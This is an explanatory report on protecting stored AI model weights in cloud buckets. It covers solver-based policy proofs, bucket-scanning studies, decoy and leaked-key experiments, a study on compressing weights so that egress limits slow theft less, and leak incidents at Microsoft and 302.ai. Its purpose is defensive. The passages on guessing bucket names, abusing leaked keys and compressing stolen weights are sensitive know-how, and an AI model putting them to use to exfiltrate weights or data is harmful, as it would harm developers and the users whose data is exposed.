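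## Proofs and controlled experiments on access policies

An auditor who tests a bucket with sample requests learns only how it handles those requests. A program called a solver can check an access policy against every possible request. A tool first translates the policy into a logical formula, and the solver then searches for a request that makes the formula true.

### Turning a policy into a formula

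*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool Amazon built to reason about access policies. SMT, short for satisfiability modulo theories, is a technique for deciding whether any values satisfy a formula that mixes logic with text, numbers and internet addresses. Zelkova turns each statement in a policy into a condition on the principal, the action, the file and the circumstances of a request.

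The formula below represents the bucket policy on "weights-prod" and EngineerPolicy, an identity policy that lets an engineer perform every S3 action on every bucket. It includes both because an allow in either policy is enough within one AWS account.

```
allowed = (ServingReads or TrainingWrites or AdminManages or EngineerPolicy)
          and not OnlyNamedRoles
          and not OnlyCompanyNetwork
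```

Each name stands for a condition. ServingReads is true when the principal is serving-reader, the action is GetObject and the file is in "weights-prod". OnlyNamedRoles is true when somebody other than the three listed roles makes a request to "weights-prod". The developer wants to know whether any request satisfies all of this:

```
allowed
and action = GetObject
and file is in weights-prod
and principal is not one of the three roles
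```

The solver finds no such request. An allowed request can't match OnlyNamedRoles, so its principal must be one of the three roles, which the last line rules out. This proof doesn't depend on what EngineerPolicy contains, and it would still hold if the company hired a hundred more engineers and gave them all full S3 rights.

If the developer deletes OnlyNamedRoles and asks again, the solver finds a counterexample:

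| Part of the request | Value |
|---|---|
| Principal | The engineer with full S3 rights |
| Action | GetObject |
| File | weights-prod/a (any file name would do) |
| Network | vpc-0a1b2c3d, the company's own |

The request has to come from the company's network because OnlyCompanyNetwork is still in force. A developer who gave the solver only the bucket policy would miss this problem. The allow statements in that policy name only the three roles, so the solver would find no unlisted reader with or without the deny statement.

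A customer can write a second policy that describes the most access anyone should have, and Zelkova checks whether the real policy allows anything more. In 2018, Zelkova returned only yes or no, and Backes and colleagues listed returning the concrete request as future work.

Checks that only search a policy's text for risky patterns flag some safe policies and miss some unsafe ones. AWS gives the example of a bucket policy that allows everybody and then denies everybody outside one organisation. A search for asterisks would flag it as public, but it isn't. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue whose policy seems to accept messages from only one source. Its condition also holds when a request names no source, so anyone can send messages.

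Wildcards are the hard part for a solver because, in the worst case, the time needed to compare patterns grows extremely fast with their length. Two widely used solvers failed to prove that every text matching "ab\*b\*b\*b" also matches "a\*b\*b\*b". Amazon wrote a third solver for such patterns, and Zelkova runs all three at once and uses the first answer. If no solver answers in time, Zelkova returns "unknown", which a developer should treat as a failed check.

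### Proving that a bucket isn't public

Amazon uses the same approach in Block Public Access, the S3 setting that overrides policies that would open a bucket to the public. In *Block Public Access*, Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020) say a policy has Trust Safety if it gives access only to trusted principals. S3 handles millions of requests per second, so running a solver on everything would be too slow. The tool instead removes the parts of a policy that concern trusted principals and examines the much smaller remainder. A simple check of the remainder is usually enough.

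*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) describes how an AWS tool decides whether an access policy is public. Customers don't tell AWS whom they trust, so the tool takes the trusted accounts, networks and users from the policy itself, and treats the policy as public if it allows access beyond that small set. This is harder with internet addresses, because a policy that lists a range of them can look public if each address is counted separately.

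This works well against accidentally opening a bucket to the whole internet, but it doesn't catch a bucket that is open to the whole company. The copy of the weights in "scratch", which every engineer can read, would pass.

### Combining policies and counting requests

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, and combining the results is harder than the "weights-prod" example suggests. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a role and a bucket in different AWS accounts. The bucket's policy allows the role's account as a whole but doesn't mention the role. The role's own policy allows it to read the bucket. AWS allows the request, because the bucket's owner has left it to the other account to decide which of its roles get access. A tool that required both policies to match would wrongly predict a refusal, because the bucket policy, taken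 alone, doesn't match the role.

Barnett and colleagues built a tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, that models how permissions are passed on in this way. Amazon uses it to find every principal that can reach certain highly sensitive data under its policies, and to test changes to organisation-wide rules before they take effect. A developer would want the same two checks for its weights. When Barnett and colleagues published, however, the tool was an internal Amazon service, and they described a version for customers as a next step.

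Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, use an open-source tool called Quacky to count the requests a policy allows. The count helps show how far a policy goes beyond what its author intended, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't. One of their examples is a policy for AWS's own support systems. In December 2021, AWS changed the policy and accidentally gave those systems permission to read customers' files. AWS removed the permission after a bot noticed the change and people raised concerns on GitHub. Quacky counted 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ allowed requests for the faulty version and 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ for the corrected one.

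So removing the one permission that worried everybody reduced the count by only a fifth. The count includes every possible file name up to a certain length and does not reflect which files matter. In another example, Quacky reports that a policy admits 84 billion user identifiers, but nearly all of these are possible session names for a single role. Eiers and colleagues note that a customer can restrict the count to its real users and files, which would make the numbers far more useful. Even then, permission to read one file of unreleased weights would add less to the count than permission to read two log files.

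| Tool | What it establishes | Speed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelkova (2018) | Whether one policy allows anything that another doesn't | 99% of questions within 160 milliseconds | Millions to tens of millions of calls a day |
| Block Public Access (2020) | Whether a policy allows access beyond the trusted parties it names | Usually no need to run a solver | Millions of policies a day |
| Quacky (2022) | How many requests a policy allows | 0.77 seconds on average for S3 policies | 41 policies from AWS forums and 546 altered versions |
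| IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer (2025) | What several policies allow together | 99% of requests within 349 milliseconds | About two million requests a week |

Companies outside Amazon can build such checks too. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, describe a software company that uses Z3, a free solver from Microsoft, to show that its own staff accounts can't reach customers' data, which is very close to the question about "weights-prod". *CloudSec* (2023) offers an open-source framework for checking several kinds of policy, but reports that some questions suddenly took the solvers much longer than others. Amazon designed the open-source policy language described in *Cedar* (2024) to be easy to analyse, but S3 bucket policies use Amazon's older language. Customers of Microsoft's cloud have less to draw on, since *Quantifying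 Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) found little research devoted to Azure.

### What a proof leaves out

The proof about "weights-prod" covers principals, so it can't distinguish between people who use the same one. An engineer who has assumed the serving-reader role, a thief with the role's credentials and a stranger with a link signed with those credentials all count as the same listed reader. The developer can also analyze the role's trust policy to prove that no unapproved principal may assume the role, but no policy analysis can show who has a stolen credential.

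The proof also covers only the bucket it was written for. The copy in "scratch" has its own policy, which a solver won't check unless that bucket appears in the inventory or in a listing of all buckets. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) studies a related problem for connected devices, which is whether data can flow somewhere it shouldn't through a series of permitted steps. For weights, the question would be whether any role can read "weights-prod" and also write to a bucket with more readers. The developer would learn where unsafe copies could appear, but not whether anyone has made one.

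Analysis tools can miss some policies. An S3 bucket can have access points, which are extra entrances with their own policies. AWS's *Reviewing bucket access using IAM Access Analyzer for S3* warns that the tool doesn't analyse the policy on an access point that belongs to another account. A developer that shares weights with an outside evaluator through such an access point would have to check its policy separately.

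A proof can also be correct but useless if the query is wrong. Suppose the developer wants to check "weights-prod" and "scratch" together, but writes that the file is in both buckets instead of in either one. No file is in both, so the solver will find no request, whatever the policies allow. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examines lists of forbidden requests that people derive from written rules, and identifies a similar failure called vacuity. To guard against this, the developer can delete the deny on purpose, as in the example above, and confirm that the solver then finds the engineer's request.

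Finally, the formula has to match what AWS does. Barnett and colleagues generated about 1,500 test cases covering the ways different types of policy can combine, and their model's results matched those of AWS's code on every one. A program written from AWS's public documentation gave different results in two unusual cases, and AWS corrected the documentation. This work also led to the warning about using NotPrincipal with a permissions boundary. The tests did not cover all the ways to write a single policy. For those, Barnett and colleagues relied on Zelkova's record.

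Trials of complete zero-trust storage designs are rare and small. In *Design and Operation of AWS S3 based on Zero Trust*, Cho, Cho and Kim (2023) put an encrypted video in an S3 bucket and tested who could download it. The download worked for a user with permissions for both the storage and the encryption key. It failed for a user with neither permission and for an anonymous visitor with the file's web address.

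The anonymous attempt is the most informative, because the researchers had made the file in the bucket reachable by its address, and the missing key still stopped the download. That supports using encryption as a second layer of access control. The other failure shows little, since the user lacked both permissions and either could have been the reason. Nobody attacked the system or compared it with an ordinary setup, so the trial mainly confirms that AWS blocks the requests it is supposed to block.

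### Language models that write and explain policies

Engineers increasingly ask language models to write or explain access policies. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) tested the models' understanding of 587 AWS policies. For each policy, a model had to predict whether AWS would allow or refuse 20 requests. Half of the requests were allowed, so guessing would score 50%. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored between 59% and 68%.

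In a second test, a model explained a policy in plain English and then, in a fresh session, had to rebuild the policy from that explanation alone. A solver checked whether the two policies allowed exactly the same requests. The best model, Grok 3, succeeded for 94% of policies, while one of the reasoning models succeeded for only 36%, even though its explanations were consistent. Models without the reasoning step succeeded for between 15% and 46%. Grok 3 dates from early 2025, and current models may do considerably better, but 94% would still be too low for a weights bucket without another check, because a policy that differs slightly from the intended one looks just as convincing as a correct one.

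Vatsa and colleagues argue that this problem will persist. If an administrator can specify exactly what a policy should do, ordinary software can write it without a language model. If the specification is vague, there is nothing to check the model's policy against. This seems too pessimistic, because a developer can be vague about most of a policy and exact about the part that matters. For example, "Nobody except these three roles may read the weights" is easy to state and easy for a solver to check. A model could draft the whole policy, and the developer could reject any draft for which the solver finds a counterexample.

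Their own tool, PolicySummarizer, also pairs a language model with exact methods. It computes a precise description of the files a policy opens, which can run to thousands of characters, and has a language model shorten it. It then measures how closely the short version matches the long one, and goes back to the long one if the match is poor. For AWS policies, 91% of the short versions were exact. People who used the tool to review policy changes got 93% of answers right on the hardest part of the task, compared with 39% for those reading the raw policy. However, the summaries don't describe who may open the files, which is the important question for "weights-prod".

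Solvers can help repair policies without a language model. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023) uses counts of allowed requests to fix policies that are too broad. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, by D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues at Amazon, describes a tool that rewrites a policy into a more restrictive one. Such repair is useful as routine maintenance because policies tend to collect unneeded permissions as applications change.

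### Decoy buckets and leaked keys

Experiments with decoys measure how quickly strangers find an exposed bucket or credential. For *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues set up 112 public S3 buckets in February 2022 and watched them for six months. They named some after companies, universities and government agencies, used words that scanning tools try for others, and used random characters for 40. Each bucket held the same nine files, including a fake client list and a fake private key for logging in to a server.

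The first scan came after 40 minutes, and strangers began uploading files within 10 days. Buckets with company names drew requests from the most internet addresses, an average of 195 each. The five busiest were all named after Tesla. Most visitors only checked whether a bucket existed, but some downloaded, uploaded or tried to delete files. Visitors from 88 addresses downloaded the fake client list.

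Security companies and researchers also scan for open buckets, so not all of these visitors were criminals. To help tell them apart, the experiment included bait that an honest visitor wouldn't use. In several cases, a visitor read a document in a bucket and then tried to log in to a server with the details in it. APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) describes a follow-up with buckets named after large American companies and filled with fake financial data. Visitors preferred the buckets named after technology companies that invite outsiders to report security flaws, which suggests that some were looking for a reward.

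Scanners also search clouds other than Amazon. *Stratosphere* (2023) reports active scanning in an October 2020 experiment with 35 identically named buckets on each of three clouds (Amazon, Google and Alibaba). An AI developer should expect strangers to guess a bucket name such as "weights-prod" with the company's name in front, but a strict policy will refuse them access. None of these decoys contained model weights, so the experiments can't show whether a scanner would recognise a 140 GB file as valuable or download it.

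Leaked keys attract attention even faster:

- Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public* (2026) describes a test with 75 working AWS keys, each in a private code repository that the company made public for between one minute and 12 hours. A repository typically went unnoticed for about six minutes.
- ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports a test by another company, Cybenari, in which somebody used a token from GitHub within 127 seconds. A token on npm, a site for sharing JavaScript code, lasted 60 seconds.
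- Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes keys left on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Automated programs checked what each key could do and then tried to run AI models at the owner's expense.

Companies that sell security products ran all three tests, and they benefit from alarming results. But *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (ramimac, 2024) lists similar experiments by many different people since 2020. A diary entry from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer group that monitors attacks, reports that its author's leaked keys also drew attempts within minutes, though almost all of the attempts came from one company.

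Owners react much more slowly. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found that credentials exposed on websites stayed public for 12 months on average, although cloud credentials tended to disappear sooner.

Short-lived credentials offer limited protection. If the credentials for an hour-long serving-reader session leak on GitHub and a stranger finds them after two minutes, the stranger still has ample time to copy the weights, unless a rule such as OnlyCompanyNetwork blocks the request.

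A developer can also use decoys for its own defence. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that fake buckets and roles cost almost nothing to run and that any contact with them is suspicious. A bucket named "weights-backup" that holds no real weights and has no legitimate users could reveal an intruder or a curious insider searching for copies. The inventory has to mark the bucket as a decoy, in a field that few people can read, or the next reconciliation will report it as an unregistered copy.

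### Compressed weights and limits on outgoing data

In January 2026, Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that limits on outgoing data delay theft less than expected, because a thief can make weights much smaller than the compressed versions developers normally use, with little loss of quality. They estimate this could shorten some thefts over a limited connection from months to days.

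This changes little for an ordinary bucket, because a thief with the right credentials can copy the full weights in minutes anyway. It matters for developers that use limits on outgoing data as a main defence. Even if a developer sets its limit by assuming a copy ten times smaller than the original, the minimum RAND advises, a theft may take less time than planned.

The estimate is very uncertain. Brown and colleagues tested compression on fairly small models and calculated the theft times for a large one, without carrying out an attack. They assumed that the thief already controlled the server and faced the same small risk of detection every day. Their calculation leaves out the computation needed for compression, which the thief would have to run on the developer's machines, where it might expose the thief.

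Brown and colleagues still consider strict limits one of the simplest and most effective defences. A limit can't be lower than what customers legitimately need, and a service that sends video needs a far higher limit than one that sends only text. They suggest separating the machines that hold the language model from those that send finished images, sound or video to customers, so that the model's machines can have a much tighter limit.

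They also tested a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. The mark survived ordinary further training, but they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. The mark can't prevent a theft, but if a stolen model turned up later, a developer who had given each copy its own mark and kept the marks in the inventory could trace the model to the copy it came from. The read logs for that copy would then show which role had downloaded it.

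## Scans of deployed cloud storage and surveys of organisations

Researchers scan the internet for open buckets, security companies count the settings in their customers' cloud accounts, and organisations report their own practice in surveys. These methods help estimate how many organisations have written unsafe policies, which a solver can't show by proving that one policy is safe. Most of this work covers cloud storage in general, and none of it counts exposed model weights.

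### Finding buckets by guessing their names

Amazon doesn't publish a list of buckets, so a scanner has to guess or collect their names. Each name forms part of a web address, and the reply to an unsigned request shows whether the bucket exists. Error 404 means that it doesn't exist, and a list of files means that it is public. Error 403 means that the bucket exists but blocks unsigned requests, so an outsider can confirm that a private bucket named "weights-prod" exists.

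Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, tried nearly 8.8 million possible bucket names in the first half of 2018. Most were short combinations of letters, dictionary words or pairs of words, often with a letter removed or doubled. The rest came from links on popular websites and from passive DNS, a record of the web addresses other people's computers have looked up. The search found 240,461 real buckets.

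Anyone could list the files in 14.2% of these buckets, read at least some of the files in 11.4%, and upload files to 2.7%. The researchers tested reading by requesting the headers, but not the contents, of up to 30 random files per bucket. They ran this test only where they could list the files, so they missed buckets that block listing but let anyone who knows a file's name read it. Testing uploads required uploading a file, so they left a note explaining the problem to the owner.

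In another 101 buckets, strangers couldn't read the files but could rewrite the access control list. An attacker could give themselves read access, copy everything and then restore the old list.

*Stratosphere*, first presented in 2021, used password-guessing software to guess bucket names. The software was trained on real names from passive DNS records, search results and public code. About 60% of those names contained a recognisable word, and "prod" was one of the most common. A name such as "weights-prod" is therefore fairly easy to guess. But a hard-to-guess name is no protection either, since vulnerable public buckets were twice as likely as other public buckets to have one.

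*Stratosphere* found 173,000 buckets with a public list of files, which it reports as 13% of the total. That percentage implies a total of about 1.3 million, so the headline figure of 2.1 million appears to count a bucket more than once if several methods found it.

The team could check write permissions only on buckets with readable access control lists, which were less than a quarter of the public buckets on AWS. Of those AWS buckets, 13% let anyone add or delete files, compared with 6% on Google Cloud and 57% on Alibaba, although the Alibaba figure comes from just 123 buckets. Owners who expose their access lists may be careless in other ways too, so these shares probably don't apply to all public buckets.

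Many owners also fail to notice strangers' files. The team found warnings uploaded by other scanners in 4,769 public buckets, and 46% of the owners had kept adding files afterwards, some for years. If a bucket of training data were also writable by strangers, an attacker could add poisoned examples and the developer might never notice.

In *Stratosphere*'s sample, AWS buckets updated in the past year were four times as likely to be vulnerable as those last updated ten years earlier. Google Cloud showed no such trend. The researchers suspected that AWS's increasingly complex permissions were the cause, but less experienced users could also explain the trend. The share of vulnerable AWS buckets dipped in 2017 and 2018, around the time Amazon emailed the owners of public buckets and launched a tool for finding exposed data. It rose again within a year or so, which suggests that warnings alone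 have a short-lived effect.

### Working keys in open buckets

An open bucket can also endanger private ones if it contains a key to them. *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* (El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich, 2025) searched for keys in 453,296 open buckets that the search service GrayhatWarfare listed in January 2024. About 70% of the buckets were on AWS, and the rest were on Google Cloud, Azure and DigitalOcean.

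The researchers spent 48 days downloading about 9 million files of ten types that often contain passwords or keys, such as settings files and scripts. Software searched the files for text in the format of known kinds of key, then tested whether each match still worked on its service, without using the access any further. They found 215 working credentials, including 100 for AWS, 32 for Google Cloud and six for OpenAI.

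About one distinct file in 28,000 contained a working credential. The search covered only ten file types and excluded any kind of key that the researchers couldn't test safely. When they later checked 260 files of an eleventh type, they found three more working keys, a rate of more than 1%.

A key found in one bucket can also expose many others. One AWS credential from a government body gave access to 230 buckets. The policy on "weights-prod" would block such a key if it were used from outside the company's network, but a copy of the weights in "scratch" would have no such protection.

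Working with a volunteer security group, the researchers identified the owners of 160 of the leaks and emailed them. They then monitored the leaks for five months:

| Owner's response | Leaks |
|---|---|
| Closed the bucket and the file, and cancelled the key | 19 |
| Closed the file and cancelled the key | 18 |
| Cancelled the key only | 33 |
| Closed the file, and sometimes the bucket, but left the key working | 25 |
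| Nothing | 65 |

Owners acted on 59% of the reports but cancelled only 44% of the keys. Closing a file doesn't help if somebody has already copied the key from it. El Yadmani and colleagues suggest that owners hesitate because several live systems may depend on the same key, and cancelling it could break them. An inventory of which programs use each credential would make that decision easier.

A third of the reports led to a fix within about a day. Some of the others may have gone unanswered because a spam filter caught them, or because the bucket was abandoned or a decoy. For another 50 leaks, the researchers couldn't identify the owner and told the cloud provider instead. Only Amazon had replied by the time they submitted their paper, saying that customers were responsible for fixing such problems.

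The government body made its file private the day after the report, but the file was public again within a week. The researchers suspect that an automated system had republished it with the old permissions. A single check after the repair would have missed this, so developers need to keep comparing their buckets with the inventory even after fixing them.

The study can't show how many open buckets contain model weights, because it skipped every file over 100 MB. The largest file in a sample of 400 open Google Cloud buckets was 256 GB, nearly twice the size of the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example.

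### Amazon's 2023 default and its effect

New S3 buckets have always been private, but until 2018 nothing stopped an owner from making one public by mistake. That year Amazon added a setting called Block Public Access and turned it on by default for buckets created in the AWS web console. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) extended this default to all new buckets from April 2023, including those created by programs, but left existing buckets unchanged.

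According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, an owner can still make a new bucket public by removing the block after creating it. The default block therefore prevents only accidental exposure of new buckets, and it does not correct older buckets that were made public by mistake.

Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security software, has published the most useful later measurements, in yearly reports that cover thousands of its customers. *State of Cloud Security*, based on data from autumn 2023, found that a public access block covered 72% of S3 buckets, up from 52% a year earlier. The share had reached 79% by September 2024 (*State of Cloud Security*, 2024). *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reported that growth then levelled off.

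The share of buckets that were public hardly changed, from 1.5% in 2023 to 1.48% in 2024. Both counts were made after the switch to blocking public access by default, so any initial fall in exposure would not appear in them. If new buckets were almost never public, the share should still have fallen as customers added more of them. Either customers added few buckets that year or some owners removed the block, for example to host a website. Many of the new blocks probably protect buckets that would have stayed private anyway.

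Azure looks more encouraging. Microsoft began blocking public access by default on storage accounts created after November 2023, and the share of public containers among Datadog's customers fell from 5% to 2.6% within a year. The default can't be the whole explanation unless customers added containers very quickly. If every old public container had stayed public and no new one was, the total would have had to grow by a factor of:

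5% ÷ 2.6% ≈ 1.9

So the number of containers would have had to almost double in under a year. More likely, some owners also closed old containers, or Datadog's mix of customers changed.

El Yadmani and colleagues consider Amazon's change probably insufficient, because so many buckets with private information were still open in January 2024. The change did not solve the whole problem, but those open buckets don't show whether the new default works, because it was never meant to close old buckets. The search service's count of open AWS buckets fell from about 375,000 to 312,000 between July and November 2023, partly because the service removes entries on request. Comparing buckets created just before and just after April 2023 would be a better test, but neither Datadog nor El Yadmani and colleagues split their counts this way.

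The scans give a much higher share of public buckets than Datadog does:

| Source | Buckets counted | How they were selected | Share public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continella and colleagues | 240,461 on AWS | Guessed names, web links and passive DNS | 14.2% |
| *Stratosphere* | About 1.3 million on three clouds | Passive DNS, searches and trained guessing | 13% |
| Datadog, 2023 | Customers' S3 buckets | Customers of its security product | 1.5% |
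| Datadog, 2024 | Customers' S3 buckets | Customers of its monitoring and security products | 1.48% |

The studies sampled different buckets and counted public ones differently, so the gap doesn't mean that exposure fell by nine-tenths between 2021 and 2023. Scans that rely on web links and traffic records find many buckets that serve files to websites, and these are often public on purpose. Datadog's customers pay for security monitoring, and the company acknowledged in 2023 that this probably made its results look better than average. That year, Datadog also counted a bucket as public only if its policy let anyone read every file, which left out buckets opened through old access control lists.

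The true share of public buckets is probably between the two sets of figures and may differ between clouds. Comparitech's *Google Cloud Buckets vulnerable* reports that 131 of 2,064 Google Cloud buckets, or about 6%, were open to unauthorised access. Even at Datadog's lower rate, a developer with 2,000 buckets would have about 30 public ones.

Most public buckets seem to hold nothing secret. *Stratosphere* found files with sensitive-looking names in 10.6% of them. ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively* says that the security company Tenable found sensitive data in 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage in 2025. The *Stratosphere* team judged files only by their names and Tenable may have used a different test, so the similarity between the two figures may be partly coincidence.

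### Broad access inside customers' accounts

An internet scan can't detect a bucket, such as "scratch", that is open to a whole company. Studies of customers' accounts can, because the security company reads the policies from inside the accounts. Datadog has a commercial reason to emphasise problems that its products detect, but its customers are probably more careful than most. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is stronger.

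In 2024, Datadog found that 17.6% of the machines its customers rented from AWS had excessive access to data, such as permission to list and read every S3 bucket in the account. On Google Cloud, 33% of machines had sensitive permissions through a default service account. These included 20% that could read all the project's storage and 13% that could also change most things in the project. Both figures were slightly lower than a year earlier.

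An attacker who takes over a machine like this gets its permissions. If the machine were in the developer's AWS account, the explicit deny on "weights-prod" would still block the attacker, but they could read the copy in "scratch". This is better evidence for the two controls than the counts of public buckets, because forgotten copies are more likely to be open to colleagues and their machines than to the internet.

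Outside suppliers often have access too. Datadog customers had given an average of about ten roles to other companies' products, although half had given three or fewer. One in ten of these roles let the supplier read all the data in the account or take over the account. A developer's list of people and programs that can reach its weights has to include these suppliers.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that software on cloud machines has become easier to attack. The median number of serious known flaws in a cloud service's third-party libraries rose from 4 in February 2026 to 16 in November, after AI models became good at finding them. A flaw in the software that serves a model could give an attacker the serving-reader role from inside the company's network, and the policy on "weights-prod" would allow the attacker's request.

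#### Permanent keys

Permanent keys also remain common. The share of AWS users with an access key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026, and the share of Google Cloud service accounts with one that old rose from about 17% to 29%. In Microsoft's cloud, the share peaked at 17% in 2024 and then fell to about 13%.

Datadog (2025) puts the share of keys more than one year old at 59% on AWS, 55% on Google Cloud and 40% in Microsoft's cloud, slightly lower than the year before on all three. Datadog counts only AWS users and Google Cloud service accounts that still have an active key, so if a company deletes most of its keys but forgets a few old ones, its share of old keys rises even though the company is safer. Any old key that still works is a risk, however.

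Release software can also hold permanent keys. Among Datadog's AWS customers that use GitHub Actions, a service that builds and releases software automatically, 54% used only temporary credentials for it in 2026, up from 37% in 2024. The share was 22% on Google Cloud and 5% on Azure. If a developer's release software uploads finished weights with a permanent key, anyone who steals the key may be able to replace the model.

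Datadog also looked at cloud services that run AI models, which 16% to 23% of its customers used, depending on the provider. Nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini used permanent keys, as did 17% of those using Amazon's Bedrock. Microsoft's service creates such keys automatically, and 97% of the organisations using it left them switched on. As with public buckets, most customers appear to keep the default setting.

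These keys mainly let a thief run a model at the owner's expense or collect its answers to train another model. They don't normally give access to the bucket that stores the weights, so the figures are better evidence of how companies handle AI credentials in general than of weight theft.

#### Network limits and organisation-wide rules

In 2026, 55% of Datadog's AWS customers had at least one data perimeter, Datadog's term for a limit on which networks or accounts can reach their data. The share was 40% in 2025. Most had put these limits on individual buckets. Only 0.4% used a resource control policy, an organisation-wide rule that would also protect an unregistered copy in "scratch".

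A company counts towards the 55% if any of its policies contains at least one condition from a list, no matter how many buckets the policy leaves out. Datadog added three conditions to the list in 2026, which may explain part of the rise. The list can also miss real protection. The "weights-prod" policy limits requests with the condition aws:SourceVpcArn, which isn't on the list, so a strict search would record no perimeter for this bucket.

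In 2026, 14% of Datadog's customers ran machines in their organisation's management account, up from 9% a year earlier. Organisation-wide rules don't cover that account, and an attacker who takes over a machine in it may be able to reach the whole organisation.

Datadog's storage figures do not separate model weights or training data from other files. A small AI company might have looser controls than the average Datadog customer because it is growing quickly, or stricter ones because its weights are so valuable.

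### Inventories and breaches in surveys

Outsiders can't see whether an organisation has an inventory of its models, so researchers have to use surveys to find out, and the wording of the question matters. A manager at the developer with 40 records and 46 copies could honestly answer yes to "Do you keep an inventory of your AI models?" without knowing about the nine unregistered copies. It would be more useful to ask when the company last compared its inventory with its storage, and how many unregistered copies it found.

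Surveys of organisations that have suffered a breach need a comparison group. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 organisations had an AI-related breach, and that 90 of the 100 lacked proper access controls. This sounds like strong evidence that controls work. But if 810 of the other 900 also lacked them, the breach rates would be:

- without controls: 90 ÷ (90 + 810) = 10%
- with controls: 10 ÷ (10 + 90) = 10%

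In this invented case, the controls made no difference. Hindsight can also distort the answers, because people who have just had a breach are more likely to judge their controls inadequate than people with the same controls who have not had one.

Very broad survey questions are another problem. Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that protect AI systems, reports in *Where Cloud Security Stands Today and Where AI Breaks It* (2025) that 99% of organisations had at least one attack on their AI systems within a year. An "attack" can be anything from a failed attempt to trick a chatbot to the theft of a model, so the figure gives little idea of how often weights or training data are at risk. At that rate, only ten of every 1,000 organisations would have avoided an attack, too few to compare with the others to see whether better access controls or a more complete inventory had helped.

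## Reported leaks and break-ins

Reports of single incidents are more specific than surveys. Most describe what was in storage, which permission was wrong and who noticed. These details are enough to judge whether limiting access to a list of named accounts or keeping a current inventory would have prevented or shortened the incident. Such judgements are made in hindsight and assume that the developer would have written the access policy correctly.

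### Microsoft's link to 38 TB of private files

Microsoft's AI researchers shared a set of image-recognition models through a GitHub page that linked to the files in Azure. The storage account behind the link also held 38 TB of private data, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a report by Wiz, the security company that discovered the exposure. The data included backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

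Anyone with the link could read all of this. The link's creator had signed it with the storage account's key and made it cover the whole account instead of just the model files. The link also gave full control, so a stranger could delete or replace files. The models were in a format based on Pickle, so an attacker could have swapped in versions with hidden code, and people who followed the instructions on Microsoft's page would have run that code.

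The link went online on 20 July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October somebody extended it to 2051, presumably because the download had stopped working and a 30-year extension was the quickest repair. Microsoft disabled the link on 24 June 2023. The expiry date had worked, but it didn't end the exposure because one person could extend it.

Wiz found the link on 22 June 2023 while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that its own scanner had already flagged the same link in a scan of the company's public code, but that the finding was marked as a false positive.

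Microsoft said that the exposure included no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, but Wiz reported that the files included passwords to Microsoft services. Both could be right if the passwords no longer worked, but neither company says whether they did, or whether anyone else had used the link. Azure logs the use of such links in detail only if the owner has turned on logging for the storage account.

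To prevent this leak, Microsoft would have had to turn off access by account key as well as limit access to a list of named accounts, because links signed with an account key bypass the list. A reviewer who checked the storage account's settings would have found it private.

An inventory of links would have been hard to keep because, as Wiz explains, the user's browser creates this kind of link and Azure has no record of it. To cancel one link, the owner has to replace the account key, which breaks every other link signed with it. But an ordinary inventory of files could have shown that public models and private backups were in the same storage account, which would have been reason enough to separate them. Wiz recommends a dedicated storage account for anything meant for outsiders, which would have limited this leak to files Microsoft was already giving away.

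Microsoft advises letting signed links last an hour or less. In an hour, a 1-gigabit connection can move about 450 GB, which is just over 1% of what this link exposed but three times the size of the 140 GB model in the running example. A short expiry therefore protects a large archive much better than a single set of weights. A one-hour limit wouldn't have suited this project, because a public download page needs a link that keeps working.

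### 302.ai and other open storage

302.ai passes its customers' requests to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million of 302.ai's files, totaling 22.72 TB, in a public Azure bucket in October. Most were images, videos and audio, but more than 144,000 were chat logs, some with users' home addresses and dates of birth. Other documents covered research on developing language models.

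Anyone on the internet could read the files. Cybernews thought an accident was likely but couldn't confirm the cause, and the date the exposure began isn't public. 302.ai took the data offline after the researchers contacted the company. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had downloaded it, but this offers only limited reassurance because outsiders can't normally see the owner's access logs.

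A policy limited to named accounts would have prevented this leak, and an inventory could have shortened it. The inventory would have needed only one record for the bucket, instead of 17.6 million, with "customer data" as its sensitivity and the company's own servers as the permitted principals. The company could have compared that record with the actual policy every day.

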